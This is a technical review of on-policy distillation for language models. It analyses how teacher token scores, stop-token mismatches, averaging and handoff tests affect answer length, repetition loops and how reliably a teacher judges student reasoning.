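With immediate scores, length can matter only through the score of the token that ends the answer, the weight of each token in the loss, or the scores of the filler tokens.

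A model ends its answer by writing a special stop token, and two related models may use different ones. *When EOS Tokens Disagree* (Yang, Yu et al., 2026) found this mismatch between the base and later versions of Qwen3, Llama 3.2 and Gemma 3. Suppose a student has finished its answer and gives its stop token a probability of 0.80. The teacher gives 0.95 to its own stop token and only 0.001 to the student's. The student's stop token then scores ln(0.001/0.80), or −6.7, even though the teacher is more likely to stop than the student is.

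Yang and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B-Base on immediate scores from a Qwen3-4B teacher. The student's probability for its own stop token fell from roughly 0.8 to near zero, and many answers ran on to the length limit, often long after reaching the correct result. The student hardly ever produced the teacher's stop token, which had a probability of about $10^{-11}$, so letting either token end an answer made almost no difference. Adding up the probabilities of all stop tokens before computing the score did help. It changes the score in the example above from −6.7 to +0.17, and it kept answers much closer to the teacher's in length. In experiments with another model, K2-Horizon, answers grew again late in training even with this correction, so mismatched tokens aren't the only cause of long answers.

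The mismatch could well have affected the runs by Wang and colleagues that used the base student. In one of those runs, clipping extreme token scores led to shorter answers, as expected if very negative scores on the stop token were part of the problem. The mismatch is an unlikely cause in their padding run, because that student had been through Qwen's later training and should end its answers the same way as its teacher. It also can't explain early stopping, since it makes stopping less likely.

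The stop token could also cause early stopping in another way. Averaged over samples, an immediate-score update raises the logit of any token that scores above the average at its prefix, which is minus the reverse KL there. If stopping scores −1 and the average is −2, training makes stopping more likely, even though the teacher already gives it less probability than the student does. A student could thus learn to stop just before steps where the two models disagree strongly. With a reverse KL of 2, training stops raising the stop token's logit once the student is $e^2$, or about 7, times as likely to stop as the teacher. For a student to stop after one sentence almost every time, the teacher must give stopping there a fair probability, or the alternatives must score even worse.

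Developers combine the token losses in a batch in two common ways. Wan, Xu and colleagues (2026) used both in *Mitigating Length-Scaling Tax with Online Distillation*. They averaged within each answer and then across answers for mathematics problems, and over all tokens at once for search tasks with many steps.

Averaging within answers gives each token in an answer of $T$ tokens a weight of $1/T$, so padding an answer from 400 to 16,384 tokens cuts the weight of each reasoning token by a factor of 41. This dilution shrinks the correction but doesn't change the score. Mistakes in long answers persist because they barely affect the update, but the averaging doesn't reward the student for adding filler.

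Averaging over all tokens avoids that problem but lets long answers dominate the update. If half the answers in a batch are 16,384 tokens long and the other half are 400, the long ones supply 98% of the tokens. Wang and colleagues write their loss as an average over tokens but don't specify whether they average within each answer first.

Training can also reinforce padding directly, if the teacher gives the filler a higher probability than the student does. For example, if a student stuck in a loop gives the next repetition a probability of 0.90 and the teacher gives it 0.99, repeating scores +0.10, while the options that would break the loop together score −2.3. Training then strengthens the loop, even though it began as the student's mistake.

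Luo, Chuang and colleagues (2026), in *Demystifying OPD*, found that repetitive tokens scored higher than other tokens in all three student–teacher pairs they trained. After answers began to reach the length limit, repetitive tokens averaged about four to nine times the score of the rest. The effect should be strongest while a repetition loop is still forming, because once the student gives a token 99% probability, that token can score at most about +0.01 and has a small gradient.

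Of these routes, the filler's scores most plausibly explain the run in which Wang and colleagues saw padding. The student and teacher in that run should agree on how to end an answer, and ordinary dilution doesn't apply to immediate scores. The length limit may then have made recovery harder. An answer cut off by the limit contains no stop token, so a method that scores only the tokens the student wrote gives no direct score for stopping. Wan and colleagues guard against this in two of their three versions by comparing the models' probabilities for the stop tokens at every position, whether or not the student stopped there. Separate curves for the stop token and the filler would show which drove the growth, but Wang and colleagues plot only averages over whole answers.

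### Sums, averages and immediate scores

Xie, Zhang and colleagues (2026) say in *Trust Region Policy Distillation* that cumulative scores have an "inherent length bias". The bias arises because nothing more is added to the sum once the answer ends. Halfway through the correct solution in the table, continuing might add another −10, while stopping adds little or nothing.

Yang and colleagues work out how much this matters for an update. Let $p$ be the student's probability of stopping at some prefix, and let $C$ be the reverse KL that still lies ahead on average, counting zero if the student stops. The whole-answer update then raises the raw score of the stop token by

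$$p\,C$$

more than the immediate-score update does. With $p = 0.1$ and $C = 10$, the difference is 1. It can't be negative, so summed scores always push at least as hard towards stopping. That is useful when an answer is complete and the student might ramble on, and harmful when the student is in the middle of a solution. Immediate scores lack this pressure, which may be one reason why answers grew early in training even after Yang and colleagues had corrected the stop tokens. The difference disappears as the student comes to match the teacher, because $C$ then goes to zero. A perfect copy of the teacher also has the highest possible expected sum, so the preference for short answers is a problem on the way to that point, or for a student that can't reach it.

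A discount factor between 0 and 1 is a compromise. With a discount of 0.99, a token's credit depends mainly on the next hundred or so scores. If the scores in the earlier example are spread evenly, the first token of the 1,000-token solution receives −2.0 instead of −20, and the first token of the guess receives −1.7 instead of −2. The guess still comes out ahead, but by 0.3 instead of 18.

A less obvious fault of averages is that a perfect copy of the teacher does not have the highest expected average. Suppose a teacher writes a 10-token answer half the time and a 1,000-token answer the other half, and a student matches it exactly except in how often it chooses each. If the student also chooses each answer half the time, its expected average is zero. The expected average peaks at +0.018 when the student chooses the short answer only 19% of the time. The short answers then score well because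 the student chooses them less often than the teacher does, while the penalty for overusing the long ones is spread over 1,000 tokens.

Standard training treats the scores as fixed numbers when it computes each update, so it doesn't lead the student to that maximum. In this example, the student still settles at 50%. But a developer who compares versions of the student by average score would prefer the one that writes too many long answers.

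Xie and colleagues combine the two approaches by giving each token its immediate score plus the average of all later scores. They report that this discourages both very short and excessively long answers, though their ablations vary other parts of the method and so don't isolate the effect. Continuing the correct solution would add a penalty of only about −0.02 under this rule, so the pressure to stop early is far weaker than with a sum. The rule does little to prevent loops, however. The token that enters the loop still receives its own penalty, but for the tokens that led up to it, the average of later scores is only −0.0009. The method also compresses the scores, which in one of its settings limits the penalty for entering the loop to about −0.11 before rescaling.

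## Tests of the score on fixed sets of student answers

Researchers can test a teacher's score without training anything, so instability in training can't distort the comparison. They collect answers that a student has already written, run an outcome check on each one, have the teacher score them, and compare the scores with the check results. Most of these studies average an answer's token scores instead of adding them up, so the faults of averages, such as overly high scores for long repetitive text, also affect their results.

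### How often correct answers outscore wrong ones

The usual measure of how well a score ranks answers is the AUROC, or area under the receiver operating characteristic curve. It equals the chance that a randomly chosen correct answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one. A score unrelated to correctness gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1.

Li and colleagues calculated the AUROC for one student's answers under two teachers. The student was R1-Distill-1.5B, a small reasoning model from DeepSeek. One teacher, JustRL-1.5B, is the same model after further reinforcement learning. The other, R1-Distill-7B, is a larger model from the student's family and does slightly better than JustRL-1.5B on mathematics benchmarks. The AUROC was 0.73 for JustRL-1.5B and 0.75 for R1-Distill-7B. Either teacher would therefore order about three out of four pairs correctly, but only JustRL-1.5B improved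 the student in training.

That ranking may partly reflect how easy the problems are rather than how good the reasoning is. Li and colleagues compare the scores of all correct answers with those of all wrong ones, including answers to different problems. Easy problems get more correct answers, and probably also more predictable text on which the two models agree closely. Suppose a student solves an easy problem in 90% of attempts and a hard one in 10%, with equally many attempts at each. Suppose also that every answer to the easy problem scores −0.02 and every answer to the hard one −0.05, whether right or wrong. The score then doesn't separate correct answers from wrong ones on either problem, but the AUROC over both problems is 0.90.

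Comparing answers to the same problem avoids this. *Uni-OPD* (Hou, Peng and colleagues, 2026) requires every correct answer to a problem to score at least as high as every wrong one. Scores with a respectable AUROC can still usually fail this condition. Suppose a problem has four correct and four wrong answers, and the scores of both kinds follow bell curves of the same width. With an AUROC of 0.75 for that problem, all four correct answers would score above all four wrong ones in only about 13% of such groups, compared with 1.4% for random scores.

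Hou and colleagues illustrate the failures with two answers to one question. The wrong answer gets a high average because the teacher gives most of its tokens a higher probability than the student did. The correct answer gets a low average, even though its tokens aren't unlikely under the teacher, because the student already gave them a high probability and the teacher's can't be much higher. If both models give each token of a correct answer a probability of 0.95, the answer scores zero. A wrong answer whose tokens get 0.60 from the teacher and 0.40 from the student scores +0.41 per token, even though it is far less probable under the teacher. The examples are hand-picked, so they don't show how often either failure occurs.

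### Why equal rankings can train differently

An AUROC uses one number per answer, while a training update uses a separate score for every token. Li and colleagues use this difference to explain why R1-Distill-7B failed as a teacher. On tokens that both teacher and student considered likely, R1-Distill-7B came to disagree with the student more strongly than JustRL-1.5B did, but its gradient stayed smaller throughout. They suspect that the gradients from the larger teacher's token scores point in different directions at different positions and partly cancel when summed.

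Two teachers could rank whole answers equally well but change a student's habits differently. Suppose a student often starts sentences with "Wait". One teacher scores the word +2.0 in one place and −2.0 in another, and a second teacher scores it −0.3 both times. If the same parameters control the word in both places, the first teacher's scores cancel and leave the habit unchanged, while the second teacher's scores add up to −0.6 and weaken it.

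Li and colleagues state that they haven't tested this hypothesis, and the small gradient has at least one other possible cause. If the student gives a token a probability of 0.99 and the teacher gives it 0.50, the token scores −0.68. Its gradient is still tiny, because a small change in the token's raw score barely changes a probability that close to 1. If the disagreements are concentrated on such tokens, the scores would be large and the updates weak without any cancellation. Researchers could tell the two explanations apart by comparing the size of the individual token gradients with the size of their sum, since cancellation requires large gradients and a small sum.

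### What kinds of answer score highest

Cui, Yan and colleagues (2026), in *Gains and Collapse in On-Policy Distillation*, sampled answers from two students before any distillation, sorted the answers by average score and divided them into ten equal groups. One test used R1-Distill-1.5B with JustRL-1.5B as its teacher, as in the study by Li and colleagues. The other used Qwen3-1.7B-Base with Qwen3-4B as its teacher.

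With JustRL-1.5B, groups with higher scores contained more correct answers. Their answers were shorter and closer in length to the teacher's, and none was severely repetitive. With Qwen3-4B, answers in the higher groups were longer, more repetitive and more often cut off at the length limit, and accuracy in the top group was close to zero.

Qwen3-4B rarely writes such text itself. The table shows how each model, including the students before distillation, answered problems from the 2024 to 2026 AIME competitions.

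| Model | Correct | Average length (tokens) | Cut off at the limit | Severe repetition |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JustRL-1.5B (teacher) | 39.3% | 9,300 | 13.8% | 0% |
| R1-Distill-1.5B (its student) | 20.9% | 11,190 | 12.5% | 0% |
| Qwen3-4B (teacher) | 19.6% | 3,090 | 2.1% | 0% |
| Qwen3-1.7B-Base (its student) | 0.2% | 1,180 | 4.1% | 4.2% |

Three of the answers in Qwen3-4B's top group are repetitive nonsense with no final answer. One responds to a question about a walk to a coffee shop with a few stray characters and then 2,043 copies of "T 10". Another consists of 2,155 lines of ".slfwith", and the third repeats a fragment containing "newVal" more than 4,000 times. Averaging probably contributes to their high scores by diluting the penalty for the improbable opening.

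The mismatch between Qwen3's stop tokens may also have contributed, because an answer cut off at the length limit doesn't receive the heavy penalty that a complete answer can receive on its last token. A penalty of −6.7 lowers the average of a 100-token answer by 0.067 nats, which is large compared with typical averages, but lowers the average of a 1,180-token answer by only 0.006. The mismatch could therefore push short, complete answers down the ranking without making the teacher any less able to recognise good reasoning.

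Two features of the student limit what the test can show about Qwen3-4B. Only about one in 500 of the student's answers was correct, so the test mostly shows how the teacher orders wrong answers, not whether it puts correct ones first. Severe repetition was also uncommon. If its rate among the ranked answers was the 4.2% in the table, repetitive answers could make up at most 42% of the top group, even if all of them landed there, so the rest of the group must have scored well for other reasons.

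Cui and colleagues found a similar pattern when they replaced the Qwen3-4B teacher with Qwen3-8B or the 30-billion-parameter Qwen3-30B-A3B, so using a larger teacher didn't fix the problem for this student. All three teachers come from the same family and scored text from the same base model, so the cause could be the student's text, the way Qwen3 models respond to it, or both.

### Loops and late positions

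Fu and colleagues colour individual answers token by token to show where the teacher agrees with the student, which can't be seen in averages over thousands of answers. Their student is Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, and the teacher, OpenThinker3-7B, is the same model after further supervised training. In one answer the student falls into a repetition loop, and the teacher's probabilities for the repeated tokens stay close to the student's. The scores inside the loop are therefore near zero, so the loop is barely penalised.

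Other examples come from a run that mixed mathematics with tasks in a simulated household. After the student has effectively reached an answer, the teacher still gives high probability to filler such as "implies" and to further checking. It also gives high probability to repeated instances of "wait" and to many of the tokens in a stretch of garbled non-English text. Fu and colleagues say that some of this may come from the teacher's own habits. If so, the score accurately reflects the tendencies of a teacher that rambles. The examples don't show how often this happens, but the repetition of "wait" fits the measurements by Yu and colleagues, in which a teacher nearly always continued the loops it was given.

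Fu and colleagues also plotted the gap between the teacher's and student's log probabilities at different positions. The gaps vary more at several of the later positions, where more tokens are far less likely under the teacher than under the student. This is compatible with near-zero scores inside loops, because late positions contain both repeated text and text to which the two models assign very different probabilities.

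They interpret the wider spread as a noisier signal, but the plot alone can't establish that. Students make more mistakes later in an answer, and a reliable teacher would penalize those mistakes heavily, which would widen the spread too. The late positions also come only from long answers, which students tend to write when a problem is hard or their reasoning has gone wrong. A fairer test would use answers of similar length and mark the correct and incorrect steps in each.

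### How many answers have a score with the wrong sign

A score can rank answers well and still have the wrong sign, below zero for a correct answer or above zero for a wrong one. In *When Teacher Guidance Misleads*, Gan, Li and colleagues (2026) counted such cases during two training runs on mathematics problems. The student changed during training, so its answers weren't strictly a fixed set, but each measurement compared the scores of its current answers with an outcome check.

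| | Qwen3-8B-Base | R1-Distill-7B |
|---|---|---|
| Teacher | The same model after reinforcement learning | Skywork-OR1-Math-7B, also the same model after reinforcement learning |
| Answers with a wrong-signed score | 48.63% | 68.23% |
| Answers with a negative score | 94.25% | 92.46% |

The percentages are averages over each run. They mostly reflect the general tendency of scores on a student's own text to fall below zero, so they don't show that the teacher misjudges half to two-thirds of answers.

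In both runs, most of the wrong-signed cases are correct answers with negative scores. In the Qwen3 run, only 5.75% of answers had a score of zero or more, so wrong answers with positive scores can account for at most 5.75 of the 48.63 percentage points of wrong-signed cases. The other 42.88 points or more must be correct answers with negative scores, which is at least 88% of the wrong-signed cases. The same calculation gives at least 89% for the other run.

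This makes the wrong-signed share a poor measure of the teacher. If a teacher gave every answer the same score of −0.01, the wrong-signed share would exactly equal the student's accuracy. In Gan and colleagues' runs, the two must be close. The figures imply that 43–54% of answers were correct in the Qwen3 run and 61–76% in the DeepSeek run. The DeepSeek pair has the higher wrong-signed share largely because its student was right more often.

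Gan and colleagues write that nearly all correct answers passed their sign test at the beginning of training, and that more passed as training went on. This is hard to reconcile with these averages, which imply that at least 89% of correct answers failed the test in the Qwen3 run and at least 90% in the DeepSeek run. A pass rate that started low and then rose would fit both the averages and the rest of their description.

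A correct answer can also become more likely despite a negative score. Cui and colleagues point out that when most scores are negative, training mainly pushes token probabilities down by different amounts, so over many samples the tokens with the mildest penalties gain probability. With few samples, chance matters more, and a correct answer can lose probability because the student happened not to write a worse one.

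### Do large gaps mark actual errors?

A score that recognised errors should be most negative where the reasoning goes wrong. *Calibrating Teacher–Student Discrepancy for On-Policy Distillation* (He, Li and Chen, 2026) offers indirect evidence that part of the gap has little to do with correctness. In its experiment, Qwen3-1.7B answered 6,528 mathematics questions, and Qwen3-8B scored the same answer tokens several times, with different text inserted before the answer. The insertions included instructions to work carefully or quickly, a verdict that the solution was right or wrong, a correct or incorrect final answer, and a correct or unrelated worked solution.

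Instructions alone, which contain no information about the problem, changed the teacher's log probability by more than 0.01 nats on 29.8% of tokens. Supplying a final answer did so on 29.4% of tokens, and supplying a solution did so on 39.6%. When a correct and an incorrect final answer both changed a token's log probability by more than this, they moved it in the same direction 88.7% of the time. If these changes reflected knowledge of the right answer, their direction should have depended more on whether the supplied answer was correct.

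The threshold is low, since 0.01 nats is a change of about 1% in a probability, but some changes were much larger. With a correct solution in the context, the probability of "maybe" shifted noticeably in 97.4% of cases, by an average of 0.59 nats, or a factor of about 1.8. "However", "therefore" and "wait" were similarly sensitive, while the probabilities of digits and mathematical symbols seldom changed. A shift of 0.59 nats can reverse the sign of a small token score, but not of a penalty as large as the −3.00 in the arithmetic example.

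He et al. call the sensitive words surface forms, as opposed to mathematical content, but some of them matter to the reasoning. A student often begins a correction with "wait" or "however", so an unstable score on these words could affect whether the student learns to go back and fix a mistake. A stable score on a number, such as the 20 after "5 × 4 =", also doesn't mean the number is right.

The experiment compares the teacher with itself under different contexts, without labels for the steps where answers go wrong. It shows that the score varies for reasons unrelated to correctness, but it doesn't show that large gaps fail to coincide with errors. A direct test would be to mark the first mistaken step in each wrong answer and count how often the heaviest penalty falls there, as it did in the ice-cube example.

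*Correcting or Continuing?* reports a negative result in another setting. Yang and colleagues reworded problems to help a student solve them, and ranked the rewordings by a reward based on agreement with the teacher. The rank correlation between this reward and the student's accuracy on the reworded problems was −0.41, on a scale from −1 (opposite orders) through 0 (no relation) to 1 (identical orders). Rewordings with higher rewards thus tended to lead to fewer correct answers.

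This is weak evidence about the scores of student answers. The reward scored prompts, and wording to which a teacher assigns high probability may not help a smaller model. Yang and colleagues don't give the number of rewrites, and a correlation of this size would need at least 24 to be significant at the 5% level. There was also little accuracy to gain, since even choosing the best rewrite for each problem raised accuracy by only about two percentage points once they excluded rewrites that leaked the solution. Still, the result is a reason not to treat a teacher's probabilities as a general measure of quality.

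### Why the results differ

Some of the findings conflict less than they seem to. Li and colleagues tested ranking and Gan and colleagues counted signs, so the same teacher could produce both results.

The difference in ranking between JustRL-1.5B and Qwen3-4B is real, but their students also differed. R1-Distill-1.5B had already learned to write long worked solutions and solved about a fifth of the competition problems. Its teacher, JustRL-1.5B, was trained directly from it, so the two share a format and style. Qwen3-1.7B-Base had not been through Qwen's later training, solved almost nothing and sometimes produced gibberish. Its answers were unfamiliar to its teacher, Qwen3-4B, in format, style and content. Because the teacher and student both change, the comparison can't show which of these differences matters most. Scoring both students' answers with each teacher would help, if the models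 share a vocabulary or the researchers correct for the mismatch.

Base students don't always cause problems, since Gan and colleagues also used one, with a teacher trained from the same base model. But they measured the score's sign, not how it ranked answers, so their result neither confirms nor contradicts the idea that scores are more reliable when teacher and student share an origin.

The labels also add noise. An outcome check looks only at the final answer, and it can be wrong in both directions. Among the problems that a student seemed to solve only after distillation, Cui and colleagues found by hand three cases with the right number but an invalid derivation, and two problems where the automatic check had missed valid solutions by the original student. A test based on final answers would count a teacher as mistaken for penalizing one of those invalid derivations. These cases came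 from problems that the student rarely solved, where lucky answers make up a larger share of the apparent successes.

A fixed set can also miss behaviour that matters later in training. If a student produces a certain kind of loop once in 10,000 answers, about nine out of ten sets of 1,000 answers won't contain it. A training run with 256 answers per step and 100 steps, as in Cui and colleagues' experiments, would produce the loop two or three times even if its frequency never rose. If the teacher scores the loop highly, training on each appearance makes the next more likely. A teacher that reliably scores the student's original answers therefore may not reliably score the answers it writes halfway through training.

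Finally, these tests score only the tokens that the student wrote. After a mistaken step, a low score on the student's next token could mean that the teacher would correct the mistake or that it would continue from it in different words. Researchers have to let the teacher write its own continuation to find out which.

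## Tests in which the teacher finishes the student's answer

A handoff test starts with an answer that the student has already written. Researchers cut the answer at some point, discard the rest and let the teacher continue to a final answer, which an outcome check marks right or wrong. Repeating this from the same cut gives the teacher's success rate after the prefix $h$:

$$V_T(h) = \Pr(\text{the teacher's continuation of } h \text{ ends in a correct answer}).$$

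A student that copied the teacher perfectly from $h$ onwards would succeed at the same rate. A handoff test measures the total change in $V_T$ over a stretch of student text, while $u$ in DAgger's error bound is the largest drop that a single student token can cause.

### Accuracy after longer prefixes

Li and colleagues had a student answer 2,000 mathematics problems and kept only the answers longer than 16,000 tokens. The teacher's accuracy advantage was +0.37 when it took over after 1,000 tokens and +0.02 when it took over after 16,000. They don't define the baseline for this advantage, but they describe the test as measuring whether the teacher can improve on the student's continuation.

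Liu and colleagues had a 32-billion-parameter teacher finish AIME solutions begun by a 1.5-billion-parameter student. As the student's text grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell steadily, and so did the probability it assigned to its most likely next token. On the curve they fitted to the results, accuracy is about 70% with no student text and 48% after 14,000 tokens of it.

Liu and colleagues repeated the test after distilling the student. The teacher's success rate again starts at 70%, because with no prefix it is working alone, but it falls to 31% with prefixes of 14,000 tokens. They conclude that training carried the student further into text that the teacher can't handle. Another possibility is that the improved student finishes more of the easy problems early, so that prefixes of 14,000 tokens come from harder problems than before. *Learning Dynamics of On-Policy Distillation* (2026)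 addresses this kind of ambiguity by also having the original, untrained student continue the prefixes from each stage of training. That student's success rate gives a common measure of how hard the prefixes are.

*Meet Students Where They Are* reports the teacher's accuracy at fixed fractions of the student's answer, averaged over five sets of competition problems.

| Share of the student's answer kept | 0% | 25% | 50% | 75% | 90% |
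|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-4B, continuing Qwen3-4B-Base | 61.0% | 32.8% | 28.9% | 24.8% | 22.4% |
| R1-Distill-7B, continuing R1-Distill-1.5B | 46.6% | 40.3% | 37.1% | 37.7% | 36.5% |

Most of the loss comes in the first quarter of the answer, where Qwen3-4B loses 28 percentage points. It loses only 10 more by the last cut, so guidance doesn't seem to fade gradually with depth. *How Should Teachers Be Prepared?* (Ma, Liu and colleagues, 2026) also reports a gap at early cuts. In that study, further reinforcement learning on whole problems made the teacher better at solving problems alone but barely improved its ability to continue a student's work.

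Part of Qwen3-4B's early drop may occur because taking over an answer that a base model has already started keeps it from using its "thinking" mode, in which it reasons at length before writing its answer. The teacher seems to have used this mode when working alone. It averaged at least 51% on the four harder problem sets, even assuming it solved every problem in the easiest one, while Cui and colleagues measured 19.6% for the same model on AIME problems, with answers of about 3,000 tokens. If the teacher also scores the student's tokens without thinking first, the lower accuracy would still be the relevant one for training, but it wouldn't show that the student's mistakes had misled the teacher.

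### Correct and incorrect student answers

*Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* separated the effect of a longer prefix from the effect of a wrong one. It used Qwen3 models of three sizes on problems from four mathematics datasets, and sorted the student answers into correct and incorrect with an outcome check. As the prefixes grew longer, the teacher's accuracy fell markedly when they came from incorrect answers, but stayed level or rose when they came from correct ones.

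The teacher in this experiment is the same model as the student, but its prompt also contains a worked solution with the final answer. The decline therefore probably didn't happen because the problems were too hard for the teacher. A wrong prefix can apparently mislead a model even when its prompt includes a correct solution.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* (2026) reports the most carefully designed of these tests. The student, Qwen3-1.7B, had gone through 80 steps of distillation. The researchers drew 150 correct and 150 incorrect answers from its answers to 900 problems and cut each one at paragraph boundaries close to every eighth of its length. The student and the teacher, Qwen3-4B-Instruct-2507, each wrote 16 continuations from every cut and from the problem alone. The researchers also divided the incorrect answers by whether the teacher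 solved the problem at least half the time without the student's text.

| Student's answer | Number | Teacher alone | Teacher at the last cut | Student alone | Student at the last cut |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 150 | 93% or more | 93% or more | 81% | 94% |
| Incorrect, on a problem the teacher usually solves | 85 | 82% | 29% | 34% | 10% |
| Incorrect, on a problem the teacher usually fails | 65 | 14% | 5% | – | – |

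In the middle row, the teacher's solve rate falls 53 points, from 82% to 29%. Lucky attempts inflate the 82% a little, because it comes from the same 16 attempts that determined which problems went in this group, but this explains only a little of the fall.

The final answers suggest that some of the teacher's failures came from following the student's mistake. With no prefix, only 1% of the teacher's attempts on these 85 problems ended in the student's wrong answer. At the last cut, 35% did, which was about half of the teacher's failures. With a smaller student of 0.6 billion parameters, the teacher's accuracy fell from 89% to 38%, but only 15% of its continuations ended in the student's wrong answer.

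In the experiment with the 1.7-billion-parameter student, the problem affected about a third of the tokens the teacher scored. Incorrect answers supplied 61% of the training tokens, and 53% of those followed prefixes from which the teacher succeeded less than a fifth of the time.

Tests in which the student finishes the teacher's answer help to rule out the change of writer as the cause of the teacher's lower accuracy on student prefixes. *O$^2$PD* (2026) used Qwen3-1.7B, which solves 73.8% of a set of 500 mathematics problems alone, and Qwen3-4B, which solves 85.8%. The smaller model became more accurate the longer the prefix it received from the larger one, while the larger model became less accurate on prefixes from the smaller. *Fast and Effective On-policy Distillation from Reasoning Prefixes* (2026) found a similar gain when untrained base models continued a teacher's answers to AIME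 problems. The prefixes stopped at least 512 tokens before the end of the teacher's answer, so they were unlikely to contain the final answer. The benefit of starting from good work could still have hidden some harm from unfamiliar text in these tests.

### Problem difficulty, room to recover and the student's baseline

Long answers tend to come from hard problems, so if short answers drop out as the cut moves later, accuracy will fall even if the prefixes do no harm. Li and colleagues avoid this by keeping only answers long enough for every cut, but this limits their result to very long answers.

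A late handoff can also leave the teacher too few tokens to finish the answer. *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* allowed 16,384 tokens for the prefix and continuation together, so the teacher had fewer tokens after later cuts. It excluded student answers that had hit the limit, so the teacher always had some tokens left. The teacher's high accuracy after late cuts in correct answers only partly rules out a shortage, because finishing a good solution takes fewer tokens than finding a mistake and starting again. Giving every continuation the same number of tokens, whatever the length of the prefix, would show whether the limit lowered the teacher's accuracy.

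The third difficulty is that the teacher's lead over the student can shrink without the teacher getting worse. On the 150 correct answers in the table above, the lead falls from at least 12 percentage points to at most 6, although the teacher's own accuracy never drops below 93%. The lead shrinks because the student needs less help as it gets closer to the end of a correct solution. This effect could explain part of the result from Li and colleagues, because they report only the teacher's advantage and don't separate correct answers from incorrect ones.

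*Meet Students Where They Are* tries to remove the problem by arguing that when a student stops partway through an answer and resumes, the result is just another of its ordinary answers, so its average accuracy should be the same at every cut. On this reasoning, Qwen3-4B's lead over its student shrinks from 48.5 points to 9.9 at the last cut, entirely because the teacher gets worse. For R1-Distill-7B, the lead shrinks from 17.1 points to 6.9.

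The argument is correct for cuts after a fixed number of tokens, if answers that have already ended are scored unchanged. It isn't exact for cuts at a fraction of the answer's length, because the position of the cut then depends on how long the full answer turned out to be. Suppose half of a student's answers are correct and 1,000 tokens long, the other half are wrong and 9,000 tokens long, and the two kinds are identical for the first 600 tokens. Halfway through a correct answer, at token 500, the two kinds are still identical, so the student's continuations are correct half of the time. Halfway through a wrong answer, at token 4,500, they are always wrong. The student's average accuracy when continuing its own text is therefore 25%, compared with its ordinary accuracy of 50%.

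A decline at middle cuts can therefore appear even when none of the text is unfamiliar. In this example, the decline disappears at the 90% cut, by which point the two kinds of answer have diverged. Qwen3-4B's accuracy is lowest at 90%, so this artefact is unlikely to be the main cause of its decline.

| Study | Same mix of problems at every cut | Separates correct and incorrect answers | Accounts for difficulty | Compares with the teacher's own prefixes |
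|---|---|---|---|---|
| Li and colleagues | Yes | No | No | No |
| Liu and colleagues | Not stated | No | No | For confidence only |
| *Meet Students Where They Are* | Yes | No | No | No |
| *Outcome-Guided On-Policy Self-Distillation* | Not stated | Yes | Teacher sees a solution | No |
| *Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* | Yes | Yes | Yes | No |

None of the five measured how accurately the teacher continues its own wrong answers. If it recovers from those as rarely as it does from the student's, the cause is the mistake in the prefix, and who wrote it makes little difference. If it recovers from its own more often, the student's format or style of reasoning adds to the problem.

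*SCOPE* (2026) offers some evidence that familiarity matters too. It collected wrong answers by R1-Distill-1.5B to problems from a set of 2,000 and grouped them by their perplexity under a 7-billion-parameter teacher, which is higher when the teacher gives the student's tokens lower probabilities. The teacher corrected low-perplexity answers more readily than high-perplexity ones. All of these answers were wrong, so the difference doesn't just reflect whether an answer was correct. It may partly reflect difficulty, though, because harder problems may also produce text with higher perplexity.

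### Finishing an answer and scoring it

A handoff test measures what the teacher writes after the cut, while training uses the probabilities it gives to tokens that the student wrote. A teacher can fail most handoffs and still score tokens correctly, because each score compares the teacher's probability for a token with the student's. Suppose that after a mistake the student writes "So" 99.9% of the time and "Wait" 0.1% of the time, that the teacher's probabilities are 90% and 10%, and that only "Wait" leads to a correct answer. The teacher then fails nine handoffs out of ten, but "Wait" scores +4.61 and "So" scores −0.10, which are the right signs.

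Training on the teacher's scores could raise the student's recovery rate from 0.1% to 10%. A low success rate in a handoff test therefore limits how much the student can gain by copying the teacher from the handoff onward, but it doesn't show that training on the scores would make the student worse.

*Recovering Reliable Supervision via Critique-Guided On-Policy Distillation* tested this at 132 cuts by comparing a 64-token continuation that carried on with the error to one that corrected it. The teacher scored the correction higher by an average of 0.24 nats per token (95% confidence interval 0.19 to 0.29). The paper treats this as a failure to separate the two, because the gap grew to 1.47 when the teacher's prompt included a written critique of the error. But the smaller gap still favours the correction on average, and it adds up to about 15 nats over the passage. The average doesn't show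 how often the correction scored higher.

The teacher's correct preference is also of limited use if the student never writes the correction. *PIVOT* (2026) points out that when the teacher favours a corrective word, the rest of the training sequence is still the student's mistaken continuation. In the example above, the student writes "Wait" once in a thousand attempts. The other 999 times, the teacher scores the remaining tokens as a continuation of "So", and the student gets no practice at completing a correction.

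The teacher may also be able to point out errors it would not fix. In the same study of critiques, the researchers asked the teacher to list the mistakes in the 85 incorrect answers on problems it usually solved, without showing it the reference answer. A separate model that had the reference answer judged whether each listed mistake was real. Between 73% and 81% were, and the rate differed little between prefixes from which the teacher nearly always recovered and those from which it almost never did.

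This figure measures the share of reported errors that are real, so a teacher that lists one obvious slip and misses five others would score 100%. The judge also accepted steps that only repeated or built on an earlier mistake. Such steps become more common later in a wrong answer, which makes a valid report easier to produce. The result shows that the teacher can often identify errors when asked, but its ordinary token probabilities may reflect little of that ability.

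Conversely, a teacher can finish an answer correctly after scoring part of it badly. In the arithmetic example, the teacher gives a slightly positive score to the wrong result, 20, after "5 × 4 =". Suppose that when it continues from there, it always checks its work, notices that multiplication comes first and arrives at 14. It would pass every handoff test from that prefix, even though its score for the 20 reinforced the wrong result. Success after a cut therefore doesn't measure how the teacher scored the tokens before it.

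### Teacher confidence as a measure of reliability

Handoff tests take a lot of compute because the teacher has to write many full continuations. The peak probability takes much less, since the teacher already computes it when scoring an answer. Liu and colleagues use it to measure how well the teacher can supervise, because it falls when accuracy in the handoff test falls.

Two quantities that both change steadily with length will correlate even if they have nothing else in common, as the number of commas in the prefix and the teacher's accuracy would. A better test would compare prefixes of the same length and check whether the teacher finishes correctly more often from those where it is more confident. Liu and colleagues found that the teacher stays more confident on its own prefixes than on the student's, so length alone doesn't explain the fall in confidence, but that comparison doesn't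 measure accuracy. They also chose a pair of models in which the decline is easy to observe. They show that the teacher's and student's token probabilities agree more closely when the teacher was made by further training the student's base model.

The pattern in *SCOPE* can't hold for every kind of wrong answer, and repetition is a clear counterexample. The teacher that Yu and colleagues tested nearly always kept a student's loop going. A teacher can be almost certain of every next token in a loop, and so have low perplexity, while making no progress towards an answer.

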